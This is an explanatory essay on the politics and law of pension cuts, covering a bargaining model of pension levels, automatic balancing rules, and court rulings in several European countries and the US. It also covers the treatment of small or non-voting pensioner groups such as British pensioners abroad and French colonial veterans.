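Jean Hindriks and Sefane Cetin tried to measure how much political pressure the pension cuts already in European law will come under. They treat pension policy as a bargain between workers, who want low contributions, and retirees, who want high pensions. The stronger side gets more:

*M = [(1 − θ) ÷ θD] × [1 ÷ (1 + ε)]*

Here *M* is the average pension divided by the average wage after contributions, *D* is the number of retirees per worker, *θ* is the workers' share of bargaining power, and 1 − *θ* is the retirees' share. *ε* measures how strongly higher pensions lead people to retire early, which makes generous pensions more expensive.

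In the first section's example, four workers per retiree paid 10% each for a pension of 40. If bargaining power matches numbers, retirees have a fifth of it, and the formula gives this result when *ε* is 1.25. Now suppose there are only two workers per retiree. If retirees still have a fifth of the power, contributions stay at 10% and the pension falls to 20, so retirees bear the whole cost. If their power grows to a third, in line with their numbers, the formula gives a pension of 36.4, the same as Musgrave's equal-loss rule. (In a fuller version of the model, higher pensions also create more retirees and so more power for them, which lowers the result slightly.)

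The stress test starts with the legislated pension and works back to the share of power workers would need to bargain for it. Suppose the law in this country will reduce the pension to 30. Each worker then pays 15% and keeps 85. Under the formula, workers would need about 72% of the power to get this result, but they are only 67% of the population. Hindriks and Cetin call this difference of 5 points the democratic gap. They call the difference between the legislated pension of 30 and the bargained pension of 36.4 the benefit gap. A growing gap means that a reform increasingly requires retirees to accept less than they could bargain for given their numbers.

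They applied the test to the European Union's 2021 projections for the years from 2020 to 2050. In most countries the gap is positive and grows:

| | Legislated pensions compared with the bargain |
|---|---|
| Sweden, Poland | Below it, and the gap keeps growing |
| Spain | Further below it than in Italy |
| Austria, France, Italy | Above it at first, below it later |
| Germany | Above it at first, below it later, but always close |
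| Belgium | Workers need less power than their numbers give them throughout |

Sweden and Poland do badly on this test because notional accounts put most of the cost of ageing on retirees. Belgium has no automatic rule and covers its growing deficit from general taxes. Hindriks and Cetin find no type of pension system that consistently avoids the pressure, and they recommend broad consultation and gradual change.

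The test is useful for comparing reforms, but it cannot predict which will fail. It assumes that every country's pensions in 2019 were exactly what bargaining by numbers would produce, and the paper sets *ε* for each country to make this true. As a result, *ε*, which should measure only early retirement, also reflects differences in history, trade unions or voting systems. The workers in the model also get nothing in return for paying, unlike the middle-aged voters in Browning's argument. The projected gaps for 30 consecutive years are not independent observations, so the paper's tests of statistical significance add little evidence.

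Events only partly fit the results. The projections predate Spain's repeal of December 2021, so the Spanish gap probably includes cuts that parliament soon cancelled, as one would expect from the test. But Germany has one of the smallest gaps, and Hindriks and Cetin suggest that its balancing rules ease tension between generations, yet German politicians have for years kept the most important of those rules from working. Sweden's rule has survived even though its gap is one of the larger ones.

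### Can a rule bind a legislature that can repeal it?

An ordinary majority can abolish any of these rules, so strictly none of them binds. But repealing a rule is also politically difficult. Governments in Beetsma and Romp's model are reluctant to act, and an automatic rule makes that reluctance favour the cut, because the government now has to act, and accept the political damage, to stop it. If the yearly loss is small, governments often let it happen, as Japan's did in 2024. If the loss reaches 2% or 3% in one year, they may well intervene, as the governments of Sweden and Spain did.

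The size of the loss cannot explain why Sweden kept its rule and Spain did not. One difference is that five Swedish parties from both sides of politics had agreed on the system and continued to manage it together, so no large party could campaign against the brake without attacking its own work. In Spain the governing party had passed the 2013 rules alone, and the French government did not have a majority for its reform. These are only a few cases, and countries where parties cooperate may be better at keeping pension laws of any kind.

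The German case suggests that visibility also matters. A reduction of half a percent a year is easy to overlook, but once politicians started to argue about a pension level of 48%, that one number reflected all the small reductions, and a party could promise to defend it.

A suspended rule can still affect later policy if it resumes by default. Germany's factor returns in 2032 and France's retirement age starts rising again in 2028 unless new legislation prevents it. Politicians who want to protect pensions have to find a majority and the money each time they extend a suspension. In Spain, it is the supporters of the sustainability factor who would need a majority to bring it back.

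Putting a rule in the constitution does not necessarily make it last. In 2019, Slovakia abandoned its link between the retirement age and life expectancy and wrote a maximum retirement age of 64 into its constitution. A new government removed the maximum from the constitution the following year, and the law now links the retirement age to life expectancy again.

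## When have pensions already being paid been cut, and what did the courts do?

Sweden's brake lowered pensions already being paid, but under a rule that parliament had written years earlier. A new law that cuts the pensions of people who have already retired tests a pension promise more severely, since they have little chance to make up the loss. Governments have mostly made such cuts when they were running out of money. Courts have blocked several of them, though pensioners often recovered only part of what they had lost.

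*Reducing pensions payable* (2023), a study by the research department of the Court of Justice of the European Union, examined the laws of all 27 member states and found 13 where parliament had reduced pensions that people were already entitled to draw and a national court had reviewed the cut. In 12 of them, the reasons were at least partly economic. Courts upheld the cuts in France and the Netherlands, rejected them in Latvia, Poland, Romania and Slovenia, and gave mixed rulings in the other seven. The study does not show how a typical cut fares, since it only included countries where a cut had gone to court.

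### What the courts ask

Almost all of these courts accept that parliament may reduce a pension in payment. They disagree about the conditions.

Courts in eight of the countries treated pensions as property, but this gives retirees a right to a pension, not to a particular amount. Germany's Constitutional Court protects pensions as property only if people earned them through their own work or contributions, which excludes widows' pensions. Courts commonly require a reduced pension to be enough to live on with dignity. Some constitutions also contain a separate right to social security, which Latvia's court considers broader than the right to property.

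The principle of legitimate expectations protects people who planned their lives around the existing law. The German and Portuguese constitutional courts have both noted that retirees have little chance to adapt to a change, but neither has ruled out pension cuts. The courts weigh retirees' reliance on the old rules against the public interest, and may require a gradual transition.

Proportionality involves three questions: whether the cut helps to achieve its aim, whether a milder measure would have been enough, and whether the public benefit outweighs the harm. The size and speed of the cut matter a great deal:

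| Whose pension | Cut | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| German civil servants | 5%, spread over seven years | Allowed |
| Austrian holders of political office | 10% | Allowed |
| Italians with over €100,000 a year | 15% to 40% of the part above that | Allowed, but five years was too long |
| Austrian pensioners in a 1987 case | 38%, suddenly | Rejected |
| Greek judges | 50%, after earlier cuts | Rejected |

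Courts applying the principle of equal treatment can reach opposite conclusions. In 2012 Slovenia cut certain pensions paid from the state budget if they exceeded €622 a month, with larger cuts for larger pensions. Its Constitutional Court rejected the law because parliament had not cut all pensions. Italy's court has also rejected a levy that only pensioners had to pay. But Latvia's court objected to a cut partly because it did not spare small pensions. A government may therefore lose in court for protecting poor retirees, even though judges in another country require it.

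### Latvia: full repayment, but slowly

Latvia's economy was almost a fifth smaller in the first half of 2009 than a year earlier, and the government needed loans from the IMF and the European Union, which wanted budget savings of 500 million lats. On 16 June 2009, parliament cut old-age pensions by 10%, or by 70% for pensioners with jobs, from 1 July until the end of 2012. The Constitutional Court of Latvia (2009) noted that small pensions were not exempt, although about a third of Latvians over 65 had already been at risk of poverty in 2007.

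The 70% cut could leave a pensioner worse off for working. A woman with a pension of 200 lats and a part-time job that paid 100 would have kept 60 lats of her pension, for a total of 160. Without the job, her pension would have been 180. She could not quit before the cut began, because employees had to give a month's notice and the law took effect after two weeks.

The court accepted that parliament had a legitimate aim and that the cuts would help to achieve it. It found the law unconstitutional because parliament had not properly considered milder alternatives. Politicians had mentioned several, such as a maximum pension or higher contributions, but nobody analysed them, and officials had warned in a note attached to the bill that it might be unconstitutional. The government argued that it had promised the cuts to its lenders. The judges said that the lenders had set a savings target and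 the government itself had chosen to cut pensions to meet it, and that such a promise could not override a constitutional right.

The judges also found that bad decisions had contributed to the deficit in the social insurance budget. In 2008 Latvia had started paying a parental benefit from this budget without raising contributions. The benefit was expected to cost about 83 million lats in 2009, nearly as much as the 88 million the pension cuts were supposed to save. The budget still had reserves of about 767 million lats in December, though these were falling by 17 million a month.

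On 21 December 2009, less than six months after the cuts began, the court annulled them from the day they were passed. More than 9,000 pensioners had complained (Magone, 2009, *Constitutional Court overrules government on pensions*), but the ruling covered everyone affected. The government had to stop the deductions by 1 March 2010 and repay them in full by 1 July 2015. Repayment could therefore take more than five years, and some of the oldest pensioners would presumably die before it was complete.

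The court did not rule out temporary cuts in a future crisis, but parliament would have to arrange repayment at the same time, and exempt some groups or cut their pensions by a different amount. With repayment, the cut would be something like a forced loan from pensioners.

### Romania: a cut that never took effect

In 2010 the Romanian government planned to cut pensions by 15% and public-sector wages by 25%. JURIST's *Romania high court rules pension cuts unconstitutional* (2010) reports that the package was meant to keep the budget deficit within the 6.8% limit attached to an IMF loan. According to the Romanian Constitutional Court's *Decizia Nr.872* (2010), the cuts were to last until the end of the year, with a minimum pension of 350 lei a month. A pension of 400 lei would therefore have fallen to 350 instead of 340.

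Romania's Constitutional Court rejected the pension cut on 25 June 2010, before it took effect. According to HotNews' *Romanian Constitutional Court publishes the reasons on austerity measures decisions*, the court reasoned that people who pay contributions acquire a right to the amount the contribution formula produces, and that even a temporary reduction takes away part of that right. None of the other 12 countries in the EU court's study protects pensions this strongly. The Romanian court nevertheless upheld the 25% wage cut for public employees such as teachers.

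The government still had to find the money, so it raised value-added tax from 19% to 24% in July. If shops passed on the full increase, taxed goods would cost about 4% more. Pensioners escaped a 15% cut but shared a smaller loss with everyone else who bought these goods.

The strict rule applies only to the part of a pension that comes from contributions. Soldiers, police officers and judges, among others, also receive a supplement from the state budget, and parliament may generally reduce or abolish this supplement. But in 2010 the court protected the pensions of judges and prosecutors, arguing that judicial independence requires financial security. It approved a cap on these pensions in 2026, after postponing its decision five times, according to *Romania’s top court finally validates law to curb magistrates super pensions* (2026).

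### Greece: repeated cuts and a late ruling

Greece began to cut pensions in May 2010 in exchange for rescue loans from other euro countries and the IMF. The table lists the main cuts, as described in *Pension Cuts Declared Unconstitutional*, a commentary on the 2015 ruling by the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court:

| Law | Main cuts | Ruling in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Christmas, Easter and holiday bonuses; a new solidarity levy on pensioners | Upheld |
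| 2011 | A higher levy; cuts for pensioners under 55, to main pensions above €1,200 a month and to supplementary pensions above €150 | Upheld |
| February 2012 | 12% for main pensions above €1,300; 10% to 20% for supplementary pensions, with a floor of €200 | Rejected |
| November 2012 | 5% to 20% for people with combined pensions above €1,000; no more bonuses for anyone | Rejected |

The thresholds exempted small main pensions from the percentage cuts, but even the poorest pensioners lost their bonuses. Like everyone else, they also paid higher taxes on consumption and heating oil.

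A pensioner from Athens sued for the €13,616 she said pension cuts had cost her. In *ΣτΕ (Ολ) 2287/2015* (2015), the Greek Council of State held that parliament may reduce pensions already being paid if public finances are exceptionally bad and it has no other way to keep the pension funds solvent. Parliament must share the burden fairly among all citizens. Pensioners must also be able to live with dignity, which includes taking part in social life in a way not too far removed from how they did when they worked.

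Before cutting pensions, parliament has to obtain a thorough scientific study of whether the cut is necessary and how it will affect living standards in combination with other measures. Only an immediate threat of economic collapse can excuse not having a study. The cuts of 2010 and 2011 fell under this exception. By 2012 the government had had two years to plan, but there was still no study, and the official explanations of the new cuts did not mention the earlier ones.

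A proper study would also have had to examine how far the state had caused the pension funds' problems. Their reserves were part of a common pool from which the Bank of Greece had invested €16.4 billion in government bonds. In 2012 the government restructured its debt and replaced these bonds with securities worth 21.5% of the bonds' face value. It then cited the funds' poor finances as a reason to cut pensions.

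The judges disagreed about how strict the test should be. Eleven would have given parliament more freedom, while one vice-president thought even an emergency could not excuse a missing study. The majority's test is largely procedural, so a cut of the same size might have survived if the government had documented its reasons properly.

The ruling gave most pensioners no back pay. Because of the state's financial difficulties, the court applied it only from its publication on 10 June 2015, except for people who had already taken legal action. Suppose two pensioners had each lost €100 a month to the second 2012 law since January 2013. If only one had already sued, that pensioner could claim about €2,900 for the period before the ruling, and the other nothing. In 2018, however, an administrative court in Thessaloniki awarded compensation for the earlier period too, because it found that the cuts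 also breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

The government kept making the deductions after the 2015 ruling, and in May 2016 a new law recalculated pensions. In 2020 the Council of State ruled that pensioners who had sued would get back the money deducted in the 11 months between the ruling and the law, and that others could still claim it, but that nobody could claim for cuts after the 2016 law, according to Keep Talking Greece (2020). Later that year the government repaid the deductions from main pensions for those months. For most people, the 2015 ruling therefore restored less than a year of payments. In 2019 the court had also rejected parts of the 2016 law, including the recalculation of supplementary pensions, again because the government had not done the necessary studies, as Keep Talking Greece's *Council of State* (2019) reports.

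### Portugal: one cut replaces another

Portuguese pensioners receive 14 payments a year, one each month plus holiday and Christmas bonuses. Under the country's rescue programme, the government suspended both bonuses for 2012 to 2014. Pensioners who lost both bonuses lost about 14% of their yearly pension. Those with less than €600 a month kept their bonuses, and those with up to €1,100 kept part of them. The Constitutional Court ruled in July 2012 that the suspension violated equal treatment, but it let the government keep that year's savings because half the budget year had already passed.

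For 2013 the government tried a narrower version, which took 90% of the holiday bonus from retired public employees. It also imposed a levy, the "extraordinary solidarity contribution", on all pensions above €1,350 a month. The rate started at 3.5% and reached 10% at €3,750, with higher rates for the largest pensions. In April 2013 the court let the levy stand but rejected the bonus cut, because retired public employees would have borne both, while public employees still at work did not pay the levy and other pensioners kept their bonuses.

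The government then planned to cut public-sector pensions above €600 by 10% from 2014. The judges unanimously rejected this in December 2013 as a breach of trust, eliminating €388 million in expected savings, according to Common Dreams (2013). The government responded by shifting part of the loss to another group of pensioners, lowering the threshold for the solidarity levy from €1,350 to €1,000. A retired civil servant with €900 a month avoided both the cut and the levy, but a retired shop assistant with €1,100 had to pay 3.5%, or about €39 a month.

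In August 2014 the court rejected a permanent replacement for the levy, and most pensioners stopped paying the levy in 2015. The government therefore could not keep its largest measure in place, but it never had to repay the money it had already collected.

### The European Court of Human Rights

Some of these pensioners also took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights. The European Convention on Human Rights does not guarantee a pension. But once a state provides one by law, the court treats it as a possession, and a reduction may violate the right to property, as PILA's *ECtHR upholds Portuguese pension levy following austerity measures* (2015) explains. The judges ask whether the cut had a basis in law, served the public interest and struck a fair balance between that interest and the pensioner's. They give governments wide discretion over economic policy.

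The Portuguese cases show how much room the European Court of Human Rights leaves governments to cut pensions. In *Da Conceição Mateus and Santos Januário v. Portugal* (2013), two retired public employees complained about losing their bonuses in 2012. The court declared the case inadmissible, without a full judgment, because the monthly pensions were unchanged and the cut was temporary. In 2015 it rejected a complaint about the solidarity levy on similar grounds. Portugal's own Constitutional Court had ruled against the same suspension of bonuses, so national constitutions can protect pensioners more strongly than the European Convention on Human Rights.

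The Greek case, *Koufaki and ADEDY v. Greece* (2013), concerned the first cuts of 2010. Ioanna Koufaki, a public-service lawyer, had lost more than a fifth of her salary, and ADEDY, a union confederation, complained about cuts to wages and pensions. The court again found the case inadmissible. It cited the exceptional crisis and held that Koufaki was not at risk of being unable to support herself. Smaller flat payments had also partly replaced pensioners' bonuses. In November 2025 the court applied the same approach to Cyprus, where 450 current and retired public employees had challenged pay and pension cuts from 2011 and 2012. Cyprus Mail's *EU court backs Cyprus on crisis era pay and pension cuts* (2025) reports that the judges considered the cuts relatively small and temporary.

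An Icelandic seaman won his case in *Kjartan Ásmundsson v. Iceland* (2004). He had received a disability pension for almost 20 years when new rules ended it. Only 54 of the fund's 689 disability pensioners lost their whole pension, while most of the others lost nothing. The European Court of Human Rights held that he had borne an excessive burden. The court seems likely to accept a cut of 5% or 10% for everyone in a crisis, but may object if a government puts the whole loss on a few people.

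### Social Security and American city pensions

In the United States, retirees have much weaker constitutional protection for Social Security than for many state and city pensions. The leading case is *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, had paid Social Security taxes for 19 years and qualified for a pension of $55.60 a month in 1955. In 1956, the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension under a 1954 law.

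The Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four. The majority held that a worker has no "accrued property rights" in Social Security, because such rights would prevent Congress from adapting the system to changing conditions. Congress had also reserved the power to amend or repeal any part of the original act. The constitution's due process guarantee still forbids a completely arbitrary withdrawal of benefits, but this test is far weaker than proportionality. Nestor lost his whole pension for conduct that was legal at the time, and the Icelandic ruling suggests a European court might have decided otherwise.

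State and city employees can often rely on contract law to protect their pensions. The US Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts, and many states treat public pensions as contracts with their employees. Some state constitutions say so explicitly. In 2015 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously rejected a pension reform that would have reduced retirees' yearly increases. But in 2014 Colorado's Supreme Court ruled that retired public employees had no contractual right to a particular yearly increase, so the state could reduce theirs from 3.5% to at most 2%.

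Bankruptcy law can override a state constitution's explicit guarantee of pensions. Michigan's constitution makes earned public pensions a contractual obligation that the state and its cities may not reduce. Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013, after losing most of its population and tax base over several decades. That December, Judge Steven Rhodes ruled that its pensions could be cut. He reasoned that the constitution made pensions contracts, and that bankruptcy exists to change contracts a debtor cannot honour. The US Constitution bars states from impairing contracts, but it does not bar Congress, which makes bankruptcy law. American cities can file for bankruptcy if their state permits it, but states cannot.

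The final plan, which took effect in December 2014, treated two groups of retirees differently:

| | Monthly pension | Yearly increase |
|---|---|---|
| Retired police and firefighters | No cut | Reduced by more than half |
| Other retired city employees | 4.5% cut | Abolished |

The loss of yearly increases, shown in the second column, matters more over time. Other retirees had been getting yearly increases of 2.25% of their original pension. After 20 years, a pension of $1,000 would have grown to $1,450, but under the plan it is cut to $955 and stays there, which leaves it 34% lower. Some of these retirees also had to return interest that the city had credited to their savings accounts. The city ended most of its spending on retirees' health care. A separate fund helps pensioners at risk of poverty.

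The cuts would have been much larger without outside help. Foundations, the state of Michigan and supporters of the city's art museum promised the pension funds about $800 million over 20 years, on condition that the city did not sell the museum's collection. Retirees voted on the plan knowing that if they rejected it, most of this money would disappear and general city pensions would fall by 27%. Both groups approved it by large majorities. Some financial creditors recovered less than a fifth of what the city owed them, so pensioners did comparatively well even though they legally ranked as ordinary creditors.

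### Where the losses went

In Latvia, Romania, Greece, Portugal and Detroit, a financing crisis determined when pensions were cut. Ageing contributed less directly, by helping to make pensions such a large part of public spending that governments needing money quickly found it hard to avoid cutting them. The Greek government gave this reason to its lenders in 2012, and pension and benefit cuts made up about a sixth of Latvia's budget savings in 2009. These cases fit the broader finding that governments tend to cut pension promises in recessions.

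Governments often exempted small pensions from cuts, but this did not guarantee that they would win in court. Greece and Portugal exempted pensions below a threshold and still lost several cases, because judges objected to the lack of a study or to the choice of whom to cut. Latvia, which cut pensions by the same 10% for everyone without a job, is the clearest example of a government failing to protect the poorest.

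Courts protected pensioners best when they ruled early. The Romanian cut and Portugal's planned 10% cut never took effect, so nothing had to be repaid. Latvia's court acted within months and ordered full repayment, but gave the government years to pay. By the time the Greek court ruled, more than two years after the 2012 cuts, refunding everybody would have been very expensive, so it denied most people back pay. A government can therefore keep some of the savings from a cut if the court rules late, even if it loses the case.

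When judges block a pension cut, a government that lacks the money still has to find it somewhere. Consumers in Romania and other pensioners in Portugal paid part of the cost. In Detroit, donors and state taxpayers did. Shifting the cost can be an improvement, because taxpayers may be better able to afford it than retirees, but judges usually have little say over who pays instead.

### The Belgian case of November 2026

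In Belgium, 26,101 people asked the Constitutional Court on 26 November 2026 to annul parts of the federal government's pension reform. The Brussels Times' *More than 26,000 people challenge Belgian pension reform before Constitutional Court* (2026) reports that the left-wing party PTB/PVDA coordinated the application. The case concerns future pensions rather than payments to people who have already retired, so the applicants still have some chance to adapt, although they argue that many cannot.

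The applicants are challenging, among other things, a penalty for retiring early. To avoid it, a person needs 35 years with at least 156 working days each and 7,020 days in total, counting certain periods without work. Someone who works exactly 156 days a year meets the first condition after 35 years, but the second only after 45. The applicants argue that this discriminates against part-time workers and women. According to Federal Planning Bureau figures quoted by one of the party's MPs, 37% of female employees who retire early risk a penalty, compared with 14% of men.

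The applicants also object to a stricter definition of a working year for early retirement, which now requires 156 days instead of 104. This can disqualify years that people worked long ago and cannot change, which raises the question of legitimate expectations. Third, they object to the calculation of government workers' pensions, which will gradually include more than the last five years. They say this reduces rights already earned.

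A coalition has announced a separate challenge. It relies on the standstill principle, which bars the Belgian state from significantly reducing social protection without good reasons of public interest, according to Business AM's *Pensioencoalitie en PVDA trekken naar Grondwettelijk Hof om pensioenhervorming aan te vechten* (2026). The court has not yet ruled, and filing a challenge does not suspend the law, according to 4Nieuws' *Pensioenhervorming* (2026).

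## What happens to pensioners who are few or have no vote?

The pensioners in the Greek, Latvian and Portuguese cases could vote and were numerous, and ageing adds to their number every year. But some pensioners are vastly outnumbered by the people who pay for them, or depend on a parliament they cannot vote for. A few such groups have done very well, while others waited half a century for payments that their former colleagues were already getting.

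### Why being few can help

A small group of pensioners is cheap to support. A pension of 40% of the average wage costs each worker 10% of her wage when there are four workers per retiree, but only 1% when there are 40. Few people would campaign against a tax that small. With *N* workers per retiree, each worker pays only 1/*N* of a pension, so even a slim chance of getting one herself can make the tax worth paying.

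The economist Gary Becker argued in 1983 that small groups can win larger transfers per member because a lower tax rate is enough to fund them. In his theory, taxpayers and recipients both put pressure on the government, and taxpayers resist more when a tax does more harm per unit of revenue. Taxes do harm by leading people to work less, for example, and economists often assume that this harm grows with the square of the tax rate. A tax of 10% then does a hundred times as much harm as a tax of 1% but raises only about ten times as much money, so it does about ten times as much harm per unit of revenue. The theory fits farming quite well. Rich countries, where farmers are few, tend to subsidise them, while many poor countries with large farming populations have taxed them.

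A small group also has fewer votes, which it must make up for in some other way. Galasso and Profeta explain that theories of this kind depend on a political process that lets a powerful minority get its way. These theories do not explain how a minority without power would do so.

US Social Security after 1950 looks like a good example of cheap generosity. According to the Social Security Administration, there were 16.5 contributing workers per beneficiary in 1950, because many old people had retired too early to qualify. Congress raised benefits by about 77% that year and eight more times by 1972:

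| Increase took effect | Size |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 77% |
| 1952 | 12.5% |
| 1954 | 13% |
| 1959 | 7% |
| 1965 | 7% |
| 1968 | 13% |
| 1970 | 15% |
| 1971 | 10% |
| 1972 | 20% |

The increases after 1950 raised a given pension by about 150% in total, while consumer prices rose by a little over 70%. Workers and employers together paid only 3% of taxable wages in 1950 and 9.2% in 1972. Ida May Fuller of Vermont, who received the first monthly pension in 1940, had paid in $24.75. She lived to 100 and collected almost $23,000.

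But there were even fewer beneficiaries in the 1940s, about one for every 42 workers in 1945, and Congress gave them no increase at all. Prices rose by about 70% between 1940 and 1950, so the large increase of 1950 did little more than make up for inflation. Congress became generous as the number of beneficiaries grew, from about 3 million in 1950 to 25 million in 1970, when there were only 3.7 workers for each. It passed each of the first four increases in the months before a congressional election. Low costs made the increases affordable, but legislators probably wanted them because a growing number of voters were drawing a pension or soon would be.

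### When each generation is twice the last

The three-generation example shows how much a small group of retirees can depend on what workers expect. Suppose each generation is twice as large as the one before. For every retiree there are then two middle-aged workers and four young ones. If each worker pays 1, each retiree gets 6.

| Voter | Share of voters | Still to pay | Still to receive | Yearly return |
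|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 57% | 1 now, 1 in 20 years | 6 in 40 years | 3.5% |
| Middle-aged | 29% | 1 now | 6 in 20 years | 9.4% |
| Old | 14% | Nothing | 6 now | No cost |

The young worker earns 3.5% a year on her contributions. At that rate money doubles in 20 years, so by the time she retires her first payment has grown to 4 and her second to 2, which add up to her pension of 6. If capital earns 2%, the pension is the better investment at every age, and everybody votes for it. When generations were the same size, the young earned nothing on their contributions and voted against it.

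Galasso and Profeta note that young people who expect the system to end before they retire see the tax purely as a cost, and the same is true of the middle-aged. Each worker then gains 1 by refusing to pay. Workers cast 86% of the votes, so the retirees lose by six to one, even though only people's beliefs have changed.

This happens only if workers are very pessimistic. If capital earns 2%, a middle-aged worker gains from paying as long as she has at least a 25% chance of getting her pension, compared with 74% when generations were equal in size. If workers think their chances are below 25%, retirees cannot save the pension on their own. They could when each generation was 40% smaller than the last, because they had 51% of the votes and could pass a pension that no worker wanted.

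Hardly any country's population grows by 3.5% a year for long, but rising wages can produce the same return. If the workforce grows by 1.5% a year and pay by 2%, young workers still earn about 3.5% on their contributions, while retirees are a larger share of the electorate than in the doubling example. Such growth probably helped make rising contributions acceptable to American workers after 1950.

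Workers in these examples have a reason to protect retirees because they will retire themselves. But soldiers from a former colony, or pensioners who have emigrated, depend on taxpayers, most of whom never expect to be in their position.

### British pensions frozen abroad

A British pensioner who moves to the United States gets the same yearly increases as one who stays at home, but one who moves to Canada gets no increases while she lives there. Britain pays increases abroad only where it is legally required to, mainly in European countries and those with a treaty that provides for them. According to Westminster Brief's record of a parliamentary debate in May 2025, 1.1 million people drew a British pension abroad. Of these, 652,000 lived in countries where pensions rise and more than 400,000 in countries where they do not, mainly Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The policy dates from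 1946, when the government first raised the contributory pension and left out pensioners overseas.

Annette Carson worked in Britain for most of her career, moved to South Africa in 1989 and paid voluntary contributions for another ten years. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Carson and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2010), her basic pension started at £67.50 a week in 2000 and was still the same when the full rate in Britain had reached £95.25. Bernard Jackson, who had worked in Britain for 50 years before retiring to Canada, had been getting £39.50 a week since 1987, which was by then about 41% of the full rate.

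Penelope Hill's case shows that only residence matters. She is an Australian who worked in Britain for almost 20 years and went home in 1982. Her basic pension started at £38.05 a week in 2000. It rose to £58.78 between 2002 and 2004, when she spent more than half her time in London, and fell back to £38.05 when she returned to Australia.

Carson sued in 2002, arguing that the government was discriminating against her because of where she lived. She lost in the High Court, in the Court of Appeal and, by four votes to one, in the House of Lords, which was then Britain's highest court. She and twelve other pensioners then went to the European Court of Human Rights. A chamber of the court ruled against them by six votes to one in 2008, and the Grand Chamber upheld that ruling by eleven votes to six in 2010.

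The judges disagreed about what contributions entitle people to. In the House of Lords' *R (Carson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2005), Lord Hoffmann saw contributions as little different from a tax, since they also pay for other benefits and part of the health service. He regarded the state pension as part of a system that gives people in Britain a basic standard of living. The government recovers some of the pension through income tax from retirees who have other income, and without the pension it would have to support many of those who do not. Neither applies to someone living in South Africa. He called the duty to help needy members of a community "national in character". Carson's lawyer had conceded that Britain could lawfully pay emigrants nothing, and Hoffmann concluded that Parliament was therefore free to decide how generous to be.

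The majority in Strasbourg largely agreed. It also rejected the comparison with pensioners in the United States, because countries sign social security treaties when the terms suit both sides, and would hardly do so if they then had to offer everyone in the world the same terms. The six dissenting judges replied that all these pensioners had paid contributions under the same rules and received their first payments under the same formula. They thought it did not matter which taxes paid for the pensions. They accepted that living costs and exchange rates differ between countries, but said this did not justify refusing any increase, since the pound loses value wherever a pensioner lives. Lord Carswell, who had dissented in the House of Lords, thought the government simply wanted to save money and had no fair reason to do so at these pensioners' expense.

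The savings from freezing these pensions are modest. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Estimated costs of uprating State Pension in frozen rate countries* (2023) put the cost of raising them all to the full rate at £930 million for 2025–26, about 0.6% of what Britain spends on the state pension. Campaigners ask only for future increases, without compensation for those already missed. The first increase would cost roughly £55 million, which campaigners present as the yearly cost, but each later increase would add to it. As the pensions minister, Torsten Bell, told the Commons, spending would eventually reach the same level as if the government had raised all the pensions at once.

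Until January 2024, Britons who had lived abroad for more than 15 years could not vote in parliamentary elections, which excluded many of these pensioners. They can now vote in the constituency where they used to live. The vote has made no difference so far, and UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026) records Bell's answer of 2 September 2026 that there are no plans to change the policy. This is an early and rather weak test of whether having the vote helps them, since 440,000 people spread evenly across Britain's 650 constituencies would come to fewer than 700 in each, and some are not British citizens or have not registered.

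The freeze is also easy to overlook in Parliament. Ministers renew it every year through regulations that take effect without a debate or vote unless a member formally objects, as the End Frozen Pensions Campaign (2026) complains. This year the same regulations raised the amount carers can earn before losing their benefit from £196 to £204 a week, so members could not reject the freeze without also rejecting the help for carers. In 1995, when members did vote on increases for all pensioners abroad, both houses turned them down by large majorities.

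But the lack of a vote cannot fully explain the policy. Britons who had lived in the United States for 20 years could not vote either, yet they got every increase because of a treaty. Canada has asked for the same terms for more than 40 years without success, and Australia ended its social security agreement with Britain in 2001 in protest. Britain signed its last agreement that included increases in 1992 and has since avoided new ones, so a foreign government's support has helped only pensioners in countries that already had such an agreement.

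### French soldiers from former colonies

The French forces that fought in Italy and then helped to liberate France in 1944 and 1945 had at most 550,000 soldiers. More than 300,000 of them were men from North and sub-Saharan Africa, not counting European settlers. After these men's countries became independent, France froze the pensions of those who had not chosen French nationality. The freeze also covered former civil servants.

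The Cour des comptes' *La décristallisation des pensions des anciens combattants* (2010), a report by the French national audit office, describes how this worked. France calculates a pension by multiplying a number of points, which depends on rank and service, by the value of a point. The laws froze both, along with the rules on who could claim, at a date that varied by country. By the late 2000s, sergeants with equivalent service were getting very different pensions:

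| Sergeant's nationality | Date of the freeze | Yearly pension |
|---|---|---|
| French | None | €7,512 |
| Djiboutian | 1977 | €3,279 |
| Senegalese | 1975 | €2,681 |
| Moroccan | 1961 | €643 |

The Moroccan sergeant got less than a tenth of the French sergeant's pension. Lower living costs do not explain the gap. The Senegalese sergeant got four times as much as the Moroccan, although Senegal is poorer, and French citizens who had moved abroad kept the full French rate. Between 1971 and 1994, governments raised some of the frozen pensions through 48 decrees that they never published in the official journal.

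Diop, a Senegalese man who had worked for the French state from 1937 to 1959, sued the government over his pension. In November 2001 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that a difference in nationality did not justify a difference in pensions, and Diop got the full amount. But the administration applied the ruling only to him, so others had to sue one by one, according to *Égalité des droits pour les anciens combattants et les anciens fonctionnaires*, a note by the French campaign groups CATRED and GISTI.

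Parliament responded in 2002 with a formula based on purchasing power in the country where each pensioner had lived when the pension began. For most people the formula gave less than they were already getting, so they received a guaranteed minimum increase of 20%. This cost €130 million in 2003, including four years of arrears, and €30 million a year after that, according to records of the Assemblée nationale. One anomaly was that a Moroccan whose pension had begun in Morocco kept the Moroccan rate even if he had since moved to France. About a thousand people were in this position.

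Public sympathy seems to have achieved more than the Diop ruling. In 2006 Rachid Bouchareb's film *Indigènes* told French audiences about the North African soldiers of the Second World War. CCME's *Vers un alignement des pensions des anciens combattants résidant à l'étranger* credits President Jacques Chirac with ending a 45-year deadlock when the film came out. The deputies voted unanimously to raise two kinds of pension to French levels from January 2007: the small flat pension for combat veterans, which 56,000 people were drawing, and disability pensions for another 27,000. According to another government answer to the Assemblée nationale, this cost an extra €110 million in the first year, or less than €2 for each person in France.

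The vote did not cover pensions for long military careers, so the Moroccan sergeant's pension stayed at €643. Pensioners who were covered had to apply for the increase, and none received back pay for the decades before 2007.

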